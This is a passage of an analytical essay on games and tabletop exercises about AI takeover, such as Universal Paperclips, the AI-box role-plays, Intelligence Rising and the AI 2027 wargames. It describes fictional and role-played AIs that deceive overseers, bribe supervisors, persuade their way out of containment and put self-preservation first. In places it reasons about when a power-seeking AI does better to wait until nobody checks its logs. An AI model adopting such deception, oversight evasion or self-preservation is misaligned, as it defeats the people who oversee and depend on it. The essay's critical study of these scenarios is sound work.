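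Yudkowsky told Wired that the game gets something important right, because the AI builds its drones but doesn't release them before it is ready. The players deserve little credit for this patience, since Lantz designed the game so that they can't release the drones until they have 100 units of trust.

Changing one rule would test how much depends on these decisions. Suppose each cash gift had a one-in-ten chance of alarming a supervisor, who would then cut trust in the AI to zero. A player with the same goal might stop bribing people and keep selling paperclips for years. The goal would be just as indifferent to people, but its danger would depend on what the supervisors did.

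### Other works that cast the player as the machine

*The Treacherous Turn* (2023) is a tabletop role-playing game in which the players together control one misaligned AI in the modern world. The title refers to an AI behaving well while it is weak and turning on people once it is strong enough, as the paperclip machine does. In the introductory scenario, the AI has learned to play games and finds itself in a new one called reality, where it scores points for expressions of human happiness. This goal is an example of Norbert Wiener's badly worded wishes, because the AI could also score points by making frightened people smile.

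Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who mentored the project, argued that it is valuable to "red team" AI safety, which means planning an attack on a defense to find its weaknesses. He also thinks writing scenarios is a badly underrated way to forecast and plan. In his view, a designer can set up whatever combination of technology, safety measures and regulation seems most likely and see what players do with it. When a reader said the emphasis on usefulness put people off, as political art tends to, Kokotajlo replied that the team had optimized the game almost entirely for fun, since nobody would learn from a game they didn't want to play.

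His argument is stronger for this game than for *Universal Paperclips*, because a facilitator plays the humans and can have them notice what the players do. If the players bribe a supervisor, the facilitator can have her call the police. A session might therefore turn up an attack that nobody at the table had thought of. This would only help with safety if someone wrote the attack down afterwards and checked whether a real company's defenses would stop it, which people don't usually do after role-playing.

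*Heart of the Machine* (2025), a commercial strategy game from Arcen Games, puts the player in charge of a sentient AI in a ruined future city. The game's designer, Chris McElligott Park, says the real goal is to find a purpose in *Heart of the Machine lets you rule the world (or destroy it)*, an interview for the Epic Games Store (Garst, 2025). Players can try to build a perfect society, but Park says that is very difficult, so most people end up killing everyone because "that's easier".

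This difference in difficulty comes from Park's design. He set out to create the evilest society he could, and says that if the player blows up a nuclear plant and kills hundreds of thousands of people, the authorities will promise to look into it. Lantz's supervisors are just as unobservant. Both designers had a practical reason to make people inattentive, since the game would end too soon if alert humans switched off the AI on the first day. But a player who knows only these two games might conclude that people don't resist, without realizing that the designers had to keep resistance weak for the games to work.

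### Playing the person in charge

Yudkowsky began his AI-box role-plays in 2002 to answer people who were certain they would never let a dangerous AI out of a sealed computer, whatever it said. He played the AI in a typed conversation lasting at least two hours, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could win just by continuing to say no, and Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favors. The first two volunteers both let him out. He later reported playing three more times for larger stakes, winning once and losing twice.

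The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders know who won but almost nothing about why. Yudkowsky may have found an argument that would work on many people, or he may have worn down two particular volunteers. The volunteers may also have decided that losing would be good publicity for a cause they cared about. If they were sincere, the results refute the claim that no gatekeeper could ever be persuaded, which was all Yudkowsky needed to do. But five conversations with volunteers can't show how often gatekeepers would give in.

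In CivAI's *We Need to Talk*, the player talks aloud with characters whose voices and replies come from an AI system, and tries to change their minds. In one storyline, a company called BrainAI may have built a dangerous superhuman AI, and the player urges the company's chief executive, Eric, to pause. Eric is afraid of upsetting his board and losing ground to competitors, and he wants to be in charge of what he considers humanity's greatest achievement.

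CivAI wants players to feel how advanced AI already is and to see how hard the coming decisions will be. The game can achieve the first aim more honestly than most fiction. Eric is invented, but a real AI system argues for him, so a player who loses an argument to it has observed something about present-day AI. The second aim depends on the story. CivAI says that in many cases nobody will know the right decision, yet it tells players to convince the characters to make "the right decision", which in Eric's case is clearly to pause. A player who wins him over has also learned little about real executives, because his stubbornness depends partly on CivAI's instructions to the AI system.

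*AI Guardians*, the game in which the player audits a deceptive AI agent, also lets the player take seven other roles in and around the same fictional company, including an engineer with a deadline, a data scientist who might have to blow the whistle, and a recruiter whose screening software has hidden biases. Decisions carry over from one role to the next, and a player who finishes the seven main routes sees their combined effect. Watson made the game to teach AI ethics and safety, and offers it free to schools with a discussion guide. Its structure addresses a weakness of the drainage story, in which the operator never learns how the engineers scored the system, because a player who has been both the engineer and the auditor knows what each of them could and could not see.

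Nobody seems to have measured what players learn from any of these works, or whether playing changes their minds. This is not surprising for *AI Guardians*, which is still in testing, or *Heart of the Machine*, which is commercial entertainment. CivAI makes the most specific claims about how its game will affect people, so it would have the most use for a study.

### The As-If Machine experiments

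The best evidence on how playing differs from reading comes from two experiments about science funding and satellite security rather than AI takeover. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system that helps people write a story about their own lives under some future policy or disaster.

A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. The system uses the answers to write an opening, predict how the event would affect that person, and plan a plot. The participant then continues the story, and whenever they pause, the system offers a few more words, which they can accept or ignore. In the first experiment, participants wrote for six minutes about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the second, they wrote for seven minutes about an attack on satellites that disrupted an ordinary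 day.

Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first wrote with the As-If Machine, the second read an expert's story on the same issue, and the third used the same writing system for an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colors. All participants then answered questions about how close the issue felt to their own life and which policies they supported. The table gives the difference between the first group and each of the others, in standard deviations.

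| | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.36 standard deviations means the average person who wrote a story felt closer to the issue than about 64 percent of those who read one.

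The first experiment probably overstates the machine's advantage, because one of its two questions about closeness asked how clearly people could imagine cuts to science funding affecting them personally, and the writers had just spent six minutes imagining that. The expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, so its readers had thought about what science achieves, not about cuts. The second comparison is fairer, because the expert's story described how an attack on satellites would disrupt everyday life. The gain in closeness was almost the same there, which makes the effect more believable.

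People who knew little about an issue gained more. Among the 488 participants least familiar with science funding, the advantage in closeness over the expert's story was 0.55, compared with 0.16 among everyone else. The less familiar group's policy views also shifted by 0.32, while the other group's hardly changed. The pattern was similar for satellites, but the difference between the two groups was statistically clear only in comparison with unrelated writing.

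Familiarity may also explain why opinions moved so much more on satellites than on science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's politics predicted their views on it better, so more people had probably made up their minds about it. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also changed the questions between experiments, from two about science funding to seven about satellites. They did not vary how settled people's opinions were, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

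AI takeover could count as either a familiar or an unfamiliar topic. Almost everyone knows the plot of *The Terminator*, but hardly anyone has thought about who can overrule the software at their city's drainage works.

### Closeness and absorption

Researchers usually explain the power of stories by narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. A transported reader pictures the scenes, cares about the characters and stops arguing with the author. Psychological closeness is how near a risk feels to one's own life, and it can occur with or without transportation. A reader can be absorbed in a novel about a submarine without feeling that submarines have anything to do with her, while a tax notice can feel very close even though it isn't absorbing.

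Ashkinaze and colleagues designed the As-If Machine around the principles of transportation, or absorption in a story, but closeness seems to have mattered more. They pooled their two experiments to compare people who had written with the machine and people who had read an expert's story, 1,265 in total. Writing made the issue feel closer, but it did not increase absorption beyond what the added closeness could explain. Closeness and absorption together explained 59 percent of the effect on policy views. About three quarters of that came through closeness alone, and the rest came from closeness making people more absorbed.

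This is likely because an expert's story can be absorbing too, so the machine had little advantage there. But the expert can't mention that this particular reader pays for everything with her phone. Many participants said the satellite story had shown them how much they relied on something they had never noticed, and about a third of those comments were about card or phone payments.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups. Participants answered the questions about closeness and policy in one sitting, so people who already favored spending more on satellite security may have reported feeling closer to the issue for that reason.

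Making a story personal also had drawbacks. Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about science funding as a policy. A drainage story set in the reader's own street might likewise leave her worrying about her cellar and forgetting the approval step. Specific details also caused problems. The 14-month wait was among the features people both praised and complained about most, because it was vivid but many did not believe it. Two people received suggestions with false personal details, including a phone call to an aunt who had died.

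### Does choosing teach better than reading?

The usual argument for games is that people learn more from decisions they make themselves than from decisions they read about. A reader can agree with the wise character throughout a story and never find out that she herself would have chosen differently. A player who gives an AI drainage system direct control, and then reads that it switched off the flood sensors, has to explain her own mistake.

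The As-If Machine experiments give this argument less support than they appear to. People who felt more in control of their story were no more likely to support the policy, and they felt only slightly closer to the issue. How much of the AI's text they had accepted also made no difference. This agrees with Fendt and colleagues' earlier finding that players often can't tell a branching story from one in which their choices change nothing. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested their system as a whole, so they can't say whether the writing mattered. A finished story about the participant's own life might have worked equally well without any participation.

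A simple experiment could separate the effect of making choices from the effect of reading the text. Half the participants would play the drainage story, and each of the others would read a record of what one player saw and chose. If the players were better a month later at predicting how a differently scored system would behave, the difference would be due to making the choices, since both groups would have read the same text.

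Such a test would also measure whether people understood the risk better, which the As-If Machine experiments did not. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked participants how close a risk felt and what they wanted done about it, immediately after the task. They acknowledge that a system like theirs could make a danger feel personally relevant even if it is invented or described inaccurately. A takeover game could likewise make players feel closer to a danger that its designer has misunderstood.

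A player can experiment in a way that a reader of a novel can't. She can go back, refuse the system's request instead of granting it, and compare the results. But this teaches her the author's rule for what each choice leads to, so the value of experimenting depends on whether that rule is right. Pilots learn from flight simulators because engineers can check a simulator against a real aircraft, but nobody can check a takeover game against a real takeover. Designers can still check some parts of the game, such as whether a system rewarded when alarms stay silent learns to silence them, and players have the most to gain from experimenting with those parts.

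### Menus, minds and free retries

As in the drainage story, players of *Universal Paperclips* and *AI Guardians* can choose only among the options the author provides. Bogost answers that people can learn to play critically, as they learn to read critically. That helps only if they notice missing options, which are easy to overlook. Asking a class what the drainage operator should have been able to do would probably help students notice them more than another playthrough would.

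A second difficulty is that a human can't play a mind cleverer than any human. Park says players know the AI in *Heart of the Machine* is sentient "because it's you", which also means it is no smarter than they are. Designers have found ways to compensate. Park lets players send notes back in time, so they can act on knowledge they shouldn't have. In *The Treacherous Turn*, several people think for one machine. Lantz lets the player cure cancer by saving up 25,000 units of computing and pressing a button. These devices give the player some of the results of superior intelligence, but they can't supply a plan that no human would think of.

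This objection counts mainly against reassuring results. If a person playing the AI talks his way out of the box, a more persuasive machine could presumably do it too, but if he fails, a better persuader might still have succeeded. Similarly, players who can't find a way to take over the world have shown only that people like them can't find one in an evening. Alarming results can also be unsound, because a facilitator may have let a bad plan work.

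Games also reward moves that would be too risky in real life. *Heart of the Machine* has no game-over screen, and a player who dies wakes up in another timeline. If each attempt to seize power has a 10 percent chance of success, a player who can try 20 times has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), and she loses only some time when she fails. An AI system whose operators would retrain it or switch it off after one failure has only one try, with a 90 percent chance of failing. Even if it wanted power as much as the player does, it might do better to wait, or never to try.

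The same problem affects players in human roles. A real drainage worker could lose their job or see their neighbors' cellars flood, while a player may grant the system direct control just to see what it does. Designers can reduce the difference by allowing only one attempt, or by making players live with an early failure for the rest of the game. They could also score a player in the machine's role on whether the machine stays in service, since an AI that gets caught on the first night achieves nothing. That player would then have a reason to wait until nobody was reading the log before tampering with the flood sensors.

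## Group exercises that play out an AI race

The drainage operator has only one machine to worry about. In a race to build advanced AI, companies and governments also have to guess what their rivals will do, and an author who writes all their moves may make them more or less sensible than they would really be. A tabletop exercise, a discussion in which people play decision-makers in an invented crisis, gives each of these roles to a different player. A facilitator decides what happens as a result of their choices.

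There is some evidence that role-play helps people predict decisions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites research in which people tried to predict how conflicts had turned out. Experts and novices both did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. When people took the opposing roles and dealt with one another, their decisions were a much better guide to the real ones. But those researchers could check the predictions against the real outcomes, which nobody can yet do for a race to transformative AI. The role-play also predicted only people's decisions, not how a new technology would behave.

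### How a round works

The facilitator first briefs the players on the situation and their roles' goals. In the eight-player game that Avin and colleagues describe, pairs of players represent the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. Players should pursue their roles' goals within realistic limits, without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, about one in ten of a player's actions should be something they think the real actor would have only a 10 percent chance of doing.

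The teams then negotiate and choose their moves, some public and some secret. A company might publicly sign a treaty against risky research but secretly tell the facilitator that it will continue the research. In later versions of the game, every team commits to its moves before learning what the others have done that turn.

The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes using dice. Teams hear the results of their secret moves in private, and everyone hears an update on the state of the world before the next turn starts from there. In one early game, the story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent and China about to found a small city on Mars. Someone had built an AI with general, human-like abilities, and the New York Times's sources were 25 to 75 percent confident that it was safe.

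In the debrief, the facilitator reveals what was hidden, and the players discuss what surprised them and record any rulings they disagree with. Avin and colleagues call this stage crucial because the outcomes of their early, free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". The facilitator decides the consequences of players' actions in these games, and the debrief is the players' main chance to question those decisions.

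### Forty-three games of *Intelligence Rising*

Those early games developed into *Intelligence Rising*. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had the idea after joining a three-person role-play about the future of AI during a visit to Oxford in 2017. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. In the game, four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that a session takes four to five hours and that attempts to shorten it have not worked well.

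*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the lessons that the three facilitators drew from 43 games, played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Each facilitator separately listed what policymakers ought to know, which storylines kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. A colleague who had not run any of the games then led a session in which the three sorted their answers into groups.

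The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The companies usually race towards it. They spend a lot of time telling governments how important safety is, but put most of their researchers on making AI more capable until late in the game. Each government draws its own country's companies into a bloc, and the Chinese government and company often plan their moves at the same table without anyone telling them to. Teams steal one another's research throughout. The game's measure of global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and typically drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

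Games often turned violent at the end, when the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one party usually broke it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave teams that were about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

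The games that went well usually involved cooperation between governments, or a pause before anyone had built the most advanced systems. Even then, a roll of the dice typically decided whether the AI was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rightly say that everyone should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to dice, but they chose to include the dice in the game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant game rules next to most of the patterns they report. Some of the patterns look less surprising once the reader knows the rules.

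| What the facilitators saw | A rule or setting that helps produce it |
|---|---|
| Governments react too slowly to new AI | Companies get ahead and cause problems unless governments act early |
| Elections disrupt American strategy | The US holds an election every second turn, and dice help decide the winner |
| Parties to a treaty break it | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it wants to |
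| The runner-up attacks the leader | Teams have victory conditions, and scores for military and cyber power |
| Several teams finish on the last turn | All teams' moves take effect together, at the end of a long turn |

The first row is the clearest case, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would outpace governments. Players who see this happen are seeing the designers' assumption. It may be a good assumption, since the paper supports it with the history of cars and social media, but the 43 games are not further evidence for it. The designers also made AI progress faster than they themselves expected, so that players would take rapid change seriously. They now think the faster pace was surprisingly accurate, though they hadn't chosen it as a forecast.

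The rules didn't require the Chinese teams to cooperate so closely, so this pattern is more informative, but it may mainly reflect the players. Most were Americans or Europeans, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. They tended to portray China as careful about AI safety. After years of watching this, the facilitators became more accepting of China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. This large change of view was based at least partly on how Westerners imagine the Chinese government, which is weak evidence for it.

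Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the study. The three facilitators designed the game and helped write the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they compared notes between games, so their accounts are not independent. The facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they ruled differently on some questions, including how safe an advanced AI system was. Many of the players already worked on AI or were training to, and all five games at conferences took place within effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The game had no teams for small companies, even though startups turned out to build many of the best systems.

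### Why the teams finish together

Two or more teams often reach radically transformative AI on the final turn, a pattern Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarize as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". If a real race ended this way, governments would have to worry about the safety measures of every leading developer, not just the company in front.

It also matters a great deal in the game, because each team that builds such a system rolls separately for its safety, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. Suppose each has a 70 percent chance of being safe. With one system, the chance of a good ending is 70 percent. With two, it is 0.7², or 49 percent, and with three, 0.7³, or about 34 percent. Whatever makes teams finish together therefore makes disaster more likely, even if every team is as careful as before.

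The rules contribute to this in several ways. The game has an American presidential election every two turns, so a turn lasts two years. If one company would finish in January of the first year and another in December of the second, both finish on the same turn. In reality, the leader would have nearly two years to use its advantage, perhaps to stop the other company from finishing at all. The facilitator also sometimes introduces a scientific breakthrough as an independent discovery, which helps several teams take the last step at once. Once players know the game is nearly over, they also have little reason to save anything for later.

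Some of the other causes exist outside the game. Real companies read one another's published research and hire one another's staff, and a government that is behind can try to steal what it can't build. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of DeepMind, which in 2019 had such a concentration of talented researchers that it seemed likely to keep attracting the best people, but OpenAI, Anthropic and others became serious competitors anyway. This is much better evidence than the games that rivals can catch up with a leader, though the paper also argues that the rising cost of computing power could leave fewer companies able to compete.

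The claim about the world may therefore be true, but the games give it little support. The designers could learn more by using three-month turns, no longer handing out breakthroughs, and ending the game without warning. If teams still finished at about the same time, theft and imitation would be the most likely reasons. If one team usually finished a year ahead, the original pattern would have come mostly from the length of the turns.

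### *AI 2027* and its two endings

A team of forecasters published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027. The company's staff find evidence that its latest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. Readers then pick an ending on the website, which makes *AI 2027* a choice-based story with a single choice.

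In the Race ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, and its successor eventually wipes out humanity. In the Slowdown ending, the committee locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. The company then builds systems whose reasoning people can follow, and humanity survives.

The writers don't claim that the two endings, offered as buttons side by side, are equally serious forecasts. They say they wrote the story one period at a time without aiming for any particular ending, which led them to Race. They added Slowdown because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls Race the only realistic path in the scenario. It says Slowdown was not meant to be realistic and contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles", though it approves of writing it as an exercise in hope.

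One reader objected that Agent-4 should have anticipated the committee's decision in Slowdown, since it runs the company's cybersecurity and knows how the staff test for misalignment. The reader asked why it hadn't hidden a way back into the network, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or leaked damaging information about the people who wanted to slow down. One of the scenario's writers called this perhaps the best objection the team had received. He replied that some of these moves were risky for Agent-4, and that manipulating the company's politics was more or less what happens in Race. None of the moves had come up in the team's wargames, he added, but this might only show that the players lacked imagination.

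The writers also published forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of AI's self-improvement, the goals AI systems would have, and security. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by a member of the team, says this research makes the scenario more than a "cool story". The research gives critics something to dispute, which is especially important because such a detailed plot can seem more likely than it is (the conjunction fallacy). But it mostly concerns the nature of the technology and how fast it will arrive. None of the forecasts covers the committee vote that determines which of the two endings occurs.

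The pace is also the first part that people can check. Early in 2026 Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. At that rate, a year of the scenario's events would take about 18 months. This is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, but it isn't evidence for one ending over the other, because both share the same 2025.

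### Playing the AI

The *AI 2027* team also runs a tabletop exercise, which lets players look for endings beyond the two on the website. AI improves at the speed given in the scenario, and the players decide how everyone responds. Players can therefore explore what people might do if AI improved that fast, but the exercise can't test whether that speed is right.

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has described playing the AI in one of these exercises. About a dozen people sat around a conference table, including players in the roles of US president and chief of staff, and one man who represented everybody working on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, and Adler's character became more capable as the rounds went on. He points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Players of *The Treacherous Turn* have the same limitation.

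Adler began by rolling dice to find out what his character valued. The character wasn't evil, but if it had to choose, it would put preserving itself ahead of doing what was right for humanity.

Rolling dice for the AI's goals fits the organizers' belief that developers don't yet know how to give AI systems the values they want. The players don't know in advance what kind of AI they will face. But because the dice set the goals, a session can't show whether a real AI would be misaligned. If four of the six faces on a die stood for dangerous goals, about two thirds of sessions would feature a dangerous AI, and the organizers would know no more about real systems than they did when they labeled the die. They can learn how people respond to an AI with dangerous goals, and whether the players discover those goals in time.

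### A cautious America and a cautious China

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, took part in two sessions with different starting conditions. In the first, the US government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organizers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the competent and worried one, and it refused to accept American dominance of AI. The other human players behaved roughly as people expect their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

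Kwa's explanation is that China had much less to bargain with. The United States has more computing power and more influence over other countries. If talks fail, it can go back to racing, so China has reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. When China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government and a leading company that don't care about the danger. In the second session it couldn't even win over trading partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

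Two sessions can't show that American caution would save the world and Chinese caution wouldn't. Besides the change of government, the AI's goals may have differed, since the organizers draw them at random. The second session also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly and wanted to try the setup again. If bolder play would have changed the result, the outcome reflects one group's choices rather than the limits of China's position.

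Kwa's argument about bargaining power is more useful than the score, because people can examine it without playing the game. They can look up how much of the world's computing power each country controls, and ask which governments would risk angering the United States by supporting a Chinese proposal. If China could offer something the Americans badly wanted, the argument would be weaker, even though the AIs had won.

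The AIs' victory also depended on how persuasive they were. Kwa noticed that an AI could effectively take over by persuasion quite early in the game, before it was superhumanly persuasive, because by then everyone important needed AI advisers. He was not sure real systems would be that persuasive. A reader questioned how few AIs there were, since copies of the same system with different instructions might pursue thousands or millions of different goals. Someone involved in the session replied that they had tried to represent this, but that the five largest groups of AIs controlled something like 90 percent of the computing power, so smaller groups could cause trouble without changing the outcome much. Anyone who expects AI to be more widely distributed has a reason to distrust the result and can identify the distribution of computing power as the assumption to change.

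### Quick rulings

Players in these exercises often have good ideas that the facilitator has only a moment to judge. One participant in an *AI 2027* wargame wanted accurate responses to the players' more creative strategies, but felt that the game was limited to the quick decisions the facilitator had time to make. The same player thought they had learned about as much from a similar exercise that took an hour and a half instead of more than six hours. Gruetzemacher had the opposite experience with *Intelligence Rising*, so longer games may be better for some purposes, such as showing how early choices limit later ones, but not for all.

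Quick rulings are even harder when the rules don't limit what players can do. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay by a game designer, describes a test of *The Endgame*, a three-round exercise for about 40 people. Teams had no budgets. The players representing OpenAI could release a new model just by announcing it, and nobody knew how much the facilitator would allow in one turn. The three people who played the public had nothing to do but complain for two rounds, and then they tried to overthrow the US government.

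Boredom is a simpler explanation for this than public anger over AI, though a spectator might take it as a warning about such anger. The same test had no team for the European Union, because EU players in an earlier version had found little to do. They would have been busier if the designer had let them fine companies or close the European market to them, so their inactivity doesn't show that the real EU will have little influence.

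The designer wants to add the missing budgets in a new version, so that teams would have to spend money, talent and computing power. This would make rulings more consistent. But the designer also wants the AI to gain abilities during the game until it is almost unstoppable, because they think a fair fight would be boring and unrealistic. Players who lost to that AI would be learning what the designer already believed.

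Defenders of such exercises reply that the players' reasoning matters, not the result, and that a doubtful ruling can even help if it starts a good argument in the debrief. This is a fair reply to the complaint that a particular cyberattack should have failed. An official who realizes during the attack that she doesn't know whom to call has learned something whether or not the attack succeeds.

But it only works if somebody records the reasoning. The written records of *Intelligence Rising* cover 17 games and mostly describe the main events and themes, so much of what players were thinking is probably lost. It also can't support claims that rest on how the games turned out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that companies and governments prioritize cooperation, partly because good outcomes in the games almost always required it. A reader who doubts the facilitators' rulings has reason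 to doubt that argument, but the paper also gives some support that doesn't depend on the games, by comparing AI with climate change and other shared problems.

### What to take away from a session

An exercise is a good way to find out that nobody has a plan. In Kwa's second session, the AI wanted power but had some ethical limits. The American companies missed this because their safety tests mostly checked for flagrant misbehavior that this AI would have avoided. Kwa then realized that, as far as he knew, nobody had good tests for power-seeking or persuasion in real systems either. In *Intelligence Rising*, facilitators similarly found that government teams often struggled to think of any useful regulation. A real government could find out whether it has the same problem by asking its officials what they would do.

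Players also discover that they have misunderstood what other people want. Several games of *Intelligence Rising* ended in conflict despite strong safety work, because the side that was behind feared that its rival's values would dominate the world forever. Someone who works on AI safety may overlook this fear and assume that everyone will be relieved when a developer builds a safe system. The facilitators concluded that any agreement on AI would have to guarantee each side's independence, but admitted that they didn't know how to make such a guarantee believable.

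Sometimes a session leads people to a question they hadn't considered. In one of Kwa's games, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centers. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, so a month of its production suddenly equaled a much larger share of the remaining computing power. Kwa saw that the same thing could happen without a war if someone invented a far more efficient kind of AI that needed new chips, though engineers would have to judge how likely that is.

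These exercises can't show how likely any outcome is. Their results depend on the designer's settings, as in repeated runs of a computer game, and also on the facilitators' judgment and the kind of people who agree to spend a day on such a game. Other exercises start from very different premises, such as the robot insurgency in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, so combining results from several of them wouldn't help. Even the finding that no team delayed its most advanced AI is hard to interpret as a frequency, because the players had spent hours getting to that point, the game was about to end, and waiting would have meant never seeing what happened.

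Organizers could at least check how much a result depends on the facilitator. They could write down every move from a finished session and give the list to two other facilitators, who would rule on each move without knowing the first facilitator's rulings. If all three let the same cyberattack succeed, players would have less reason to blame the ruling. If they disagreed about whether the AI was safe, the organizers would know that the ending had depended on the facilitator.

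## When the story leaves open what the machine wants or who is to blame

A facilitator tells the players what happened, though the ruling may be wrong. But in some stories about dangerous machines, people die or a city floods, and the audience has to decide whether the machine meant it, misunderstood its orders, or had nothing to do with it. Such stories might teach people to keep several explanations in mind, but they might also let people keep the one they started with.

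### Ambiguous, vague and uncertain

A story has narrative ambiguity when it supports two or more incompatible accounts of what happened or why. For example, a story might suggest that either an AI system or an intruder switched off the flood sensors at a drainage works. The commands came from the system's account, but somebody had used that account's password from outside the building the same evening. "Something went wrong at the drainage works" is merely vague, because it doesn't support any particular account. An engineer's report that gives a 70 percent chance that the system switched off the sensors, and a 30 percent chance that an intruder did, isn't ambiguous either, because it states how likely the engineer thinks each possibility is.

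An author can leave at least four things open:

- **Who acted.** The password makes it unclear whether the system or an intruder switched off the sensors.
- **What the machine wanted.** Suppose the system did send the commands. It may have been after a silent alarm panel, or it may have been trying to protect the sensors from water damage.
- **Whether the cause was the machine or its users.** The engineers scored the system on silent alarms, the operator gave it direct control, and the managers left one person on duty in a storm.
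- **Whether the ending is good.** Every street is dry, and nobody can overrule the system any more.

Investigators could find out who sent the commands, and might discover what the system was pursuing. It is harder to settle with evidence who is to blame or whether an ending is good, because two readers can agree on every event and still disagree about both. At the end of Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin is pleased that the Machines run the world, but a reader who knows everything she knows could be horrified.

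### *Edgar*

In *Edgar*, a short browser game from 2024, the player's character wants an AI called Edgar to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Edgar simulates the project and reports the results. In one simulation, Edgar finishes the swarm in 54 days but takes metal from every available source, including living things. The character adds an instruction not to harm living organisms, and the next simulation goes wrong in another way. The demands grow until Edgar is supposed to prevent wars over energy and any harmful use of the new technology.

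Several players complained that the game typed these instructions for them while they pressed a key. Their one real choice is whether to go ahead. If they do, an outbreak kills everyone; otherwise, the character abandons the swarm and thinks about reversing climate change.

People who discussed the game online disagreed about what Edgar was. Some thought it was obeying literally, as the golem-like servants do in Wiener's examples. One compared it to videos in which parents make a sandwich by following their children's written instructions to the letter.

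Others thought Edgar was manipulating the player. It reports that people have died, and it can predict that the project's human leaders will shut the work down. They argued that a machine that didn't know these things mattered would not have picked them out of the billions of other facts in each simulation. On this view, Edgar fully understands the instructions and uses its reports to trick the player into believing that better wording would help.

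Still others blamed the author. The project takes 54 days whether or not Edgar gets metal from people, so Edgar has no obvious reason to bother with them, except that it makes a good joke. One player objected that the outbreak that kills everyone who chose to do nothing had no connection with the swarm, and the author could just as easily have used an asteroid.

The argument for manipulation is clever but incomplete. One player suggested that a nervous operator had given Edgar a long list of problems to report immediately. In that case, the reports would show what the operator worried about but not what Edgar understands. Even if Edgar does understand, it may not care. To show that Edgar was scheming, a reader would need evidence that it wanted the player to go ahead. The outbreak could be that evidence. Another player pointed out that the story presents it as an accident, although a suspicious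 reader will reply that a scheming machine would have made it look like one.

Blaming the author doesn't compete with the other two explanations in the same way. The author may have written a detail only as a joke about a literal-minded machine. Such a detail isn't a clue to Edgar's motives, so readers who treat every line as evidence may be inferring motives from a joke.

### *Galatea*

*Edgar*'s players mostly saw the same events and explained them differently, whereas in Emily Short's *Galatea* (2000) the facts depend on what the player asks. The player is an art critic at an exhibition of artificial people and types commands to talk to a marble statue who has come to life. According to a placard beside her, she was not built to be animate and nobody knows why she woke.

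The conversation has at least seventy endings, according to *2000*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games. Short put the number at 30 or 40 in *Multilinear IF*, though she had lost track and thought some were barely distinct. Galatea can turn out to be a robot, a real person, a killer or a supernatural force. If the critic runs out of ideas and asks whether she is a daemon, she laughs and tells him he is unlikely to find a closer explanation. Then she turns to wood, glass, sand, salt, water and flame. Another designer, Adam Cadre, described the game as layers of "mutually exclusive worlds".

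The program records what Galatea and the critic have discussed, keeps a hidden score for her sympathy towards the critic, and tracks her mood and the tension between them. These affect what she will talk about, so the player's questions help create the answers.

Short tells players in her introduction that Galatea's behavior will depend on theirs, and they can work out roughly how by starting again and treating her differently. This is close to the lesson of *Frankenstein*, but the rule they learn is one Short wrote. No number of conversations will reveal what Galatea "really" is, because Short never decided on one answer.

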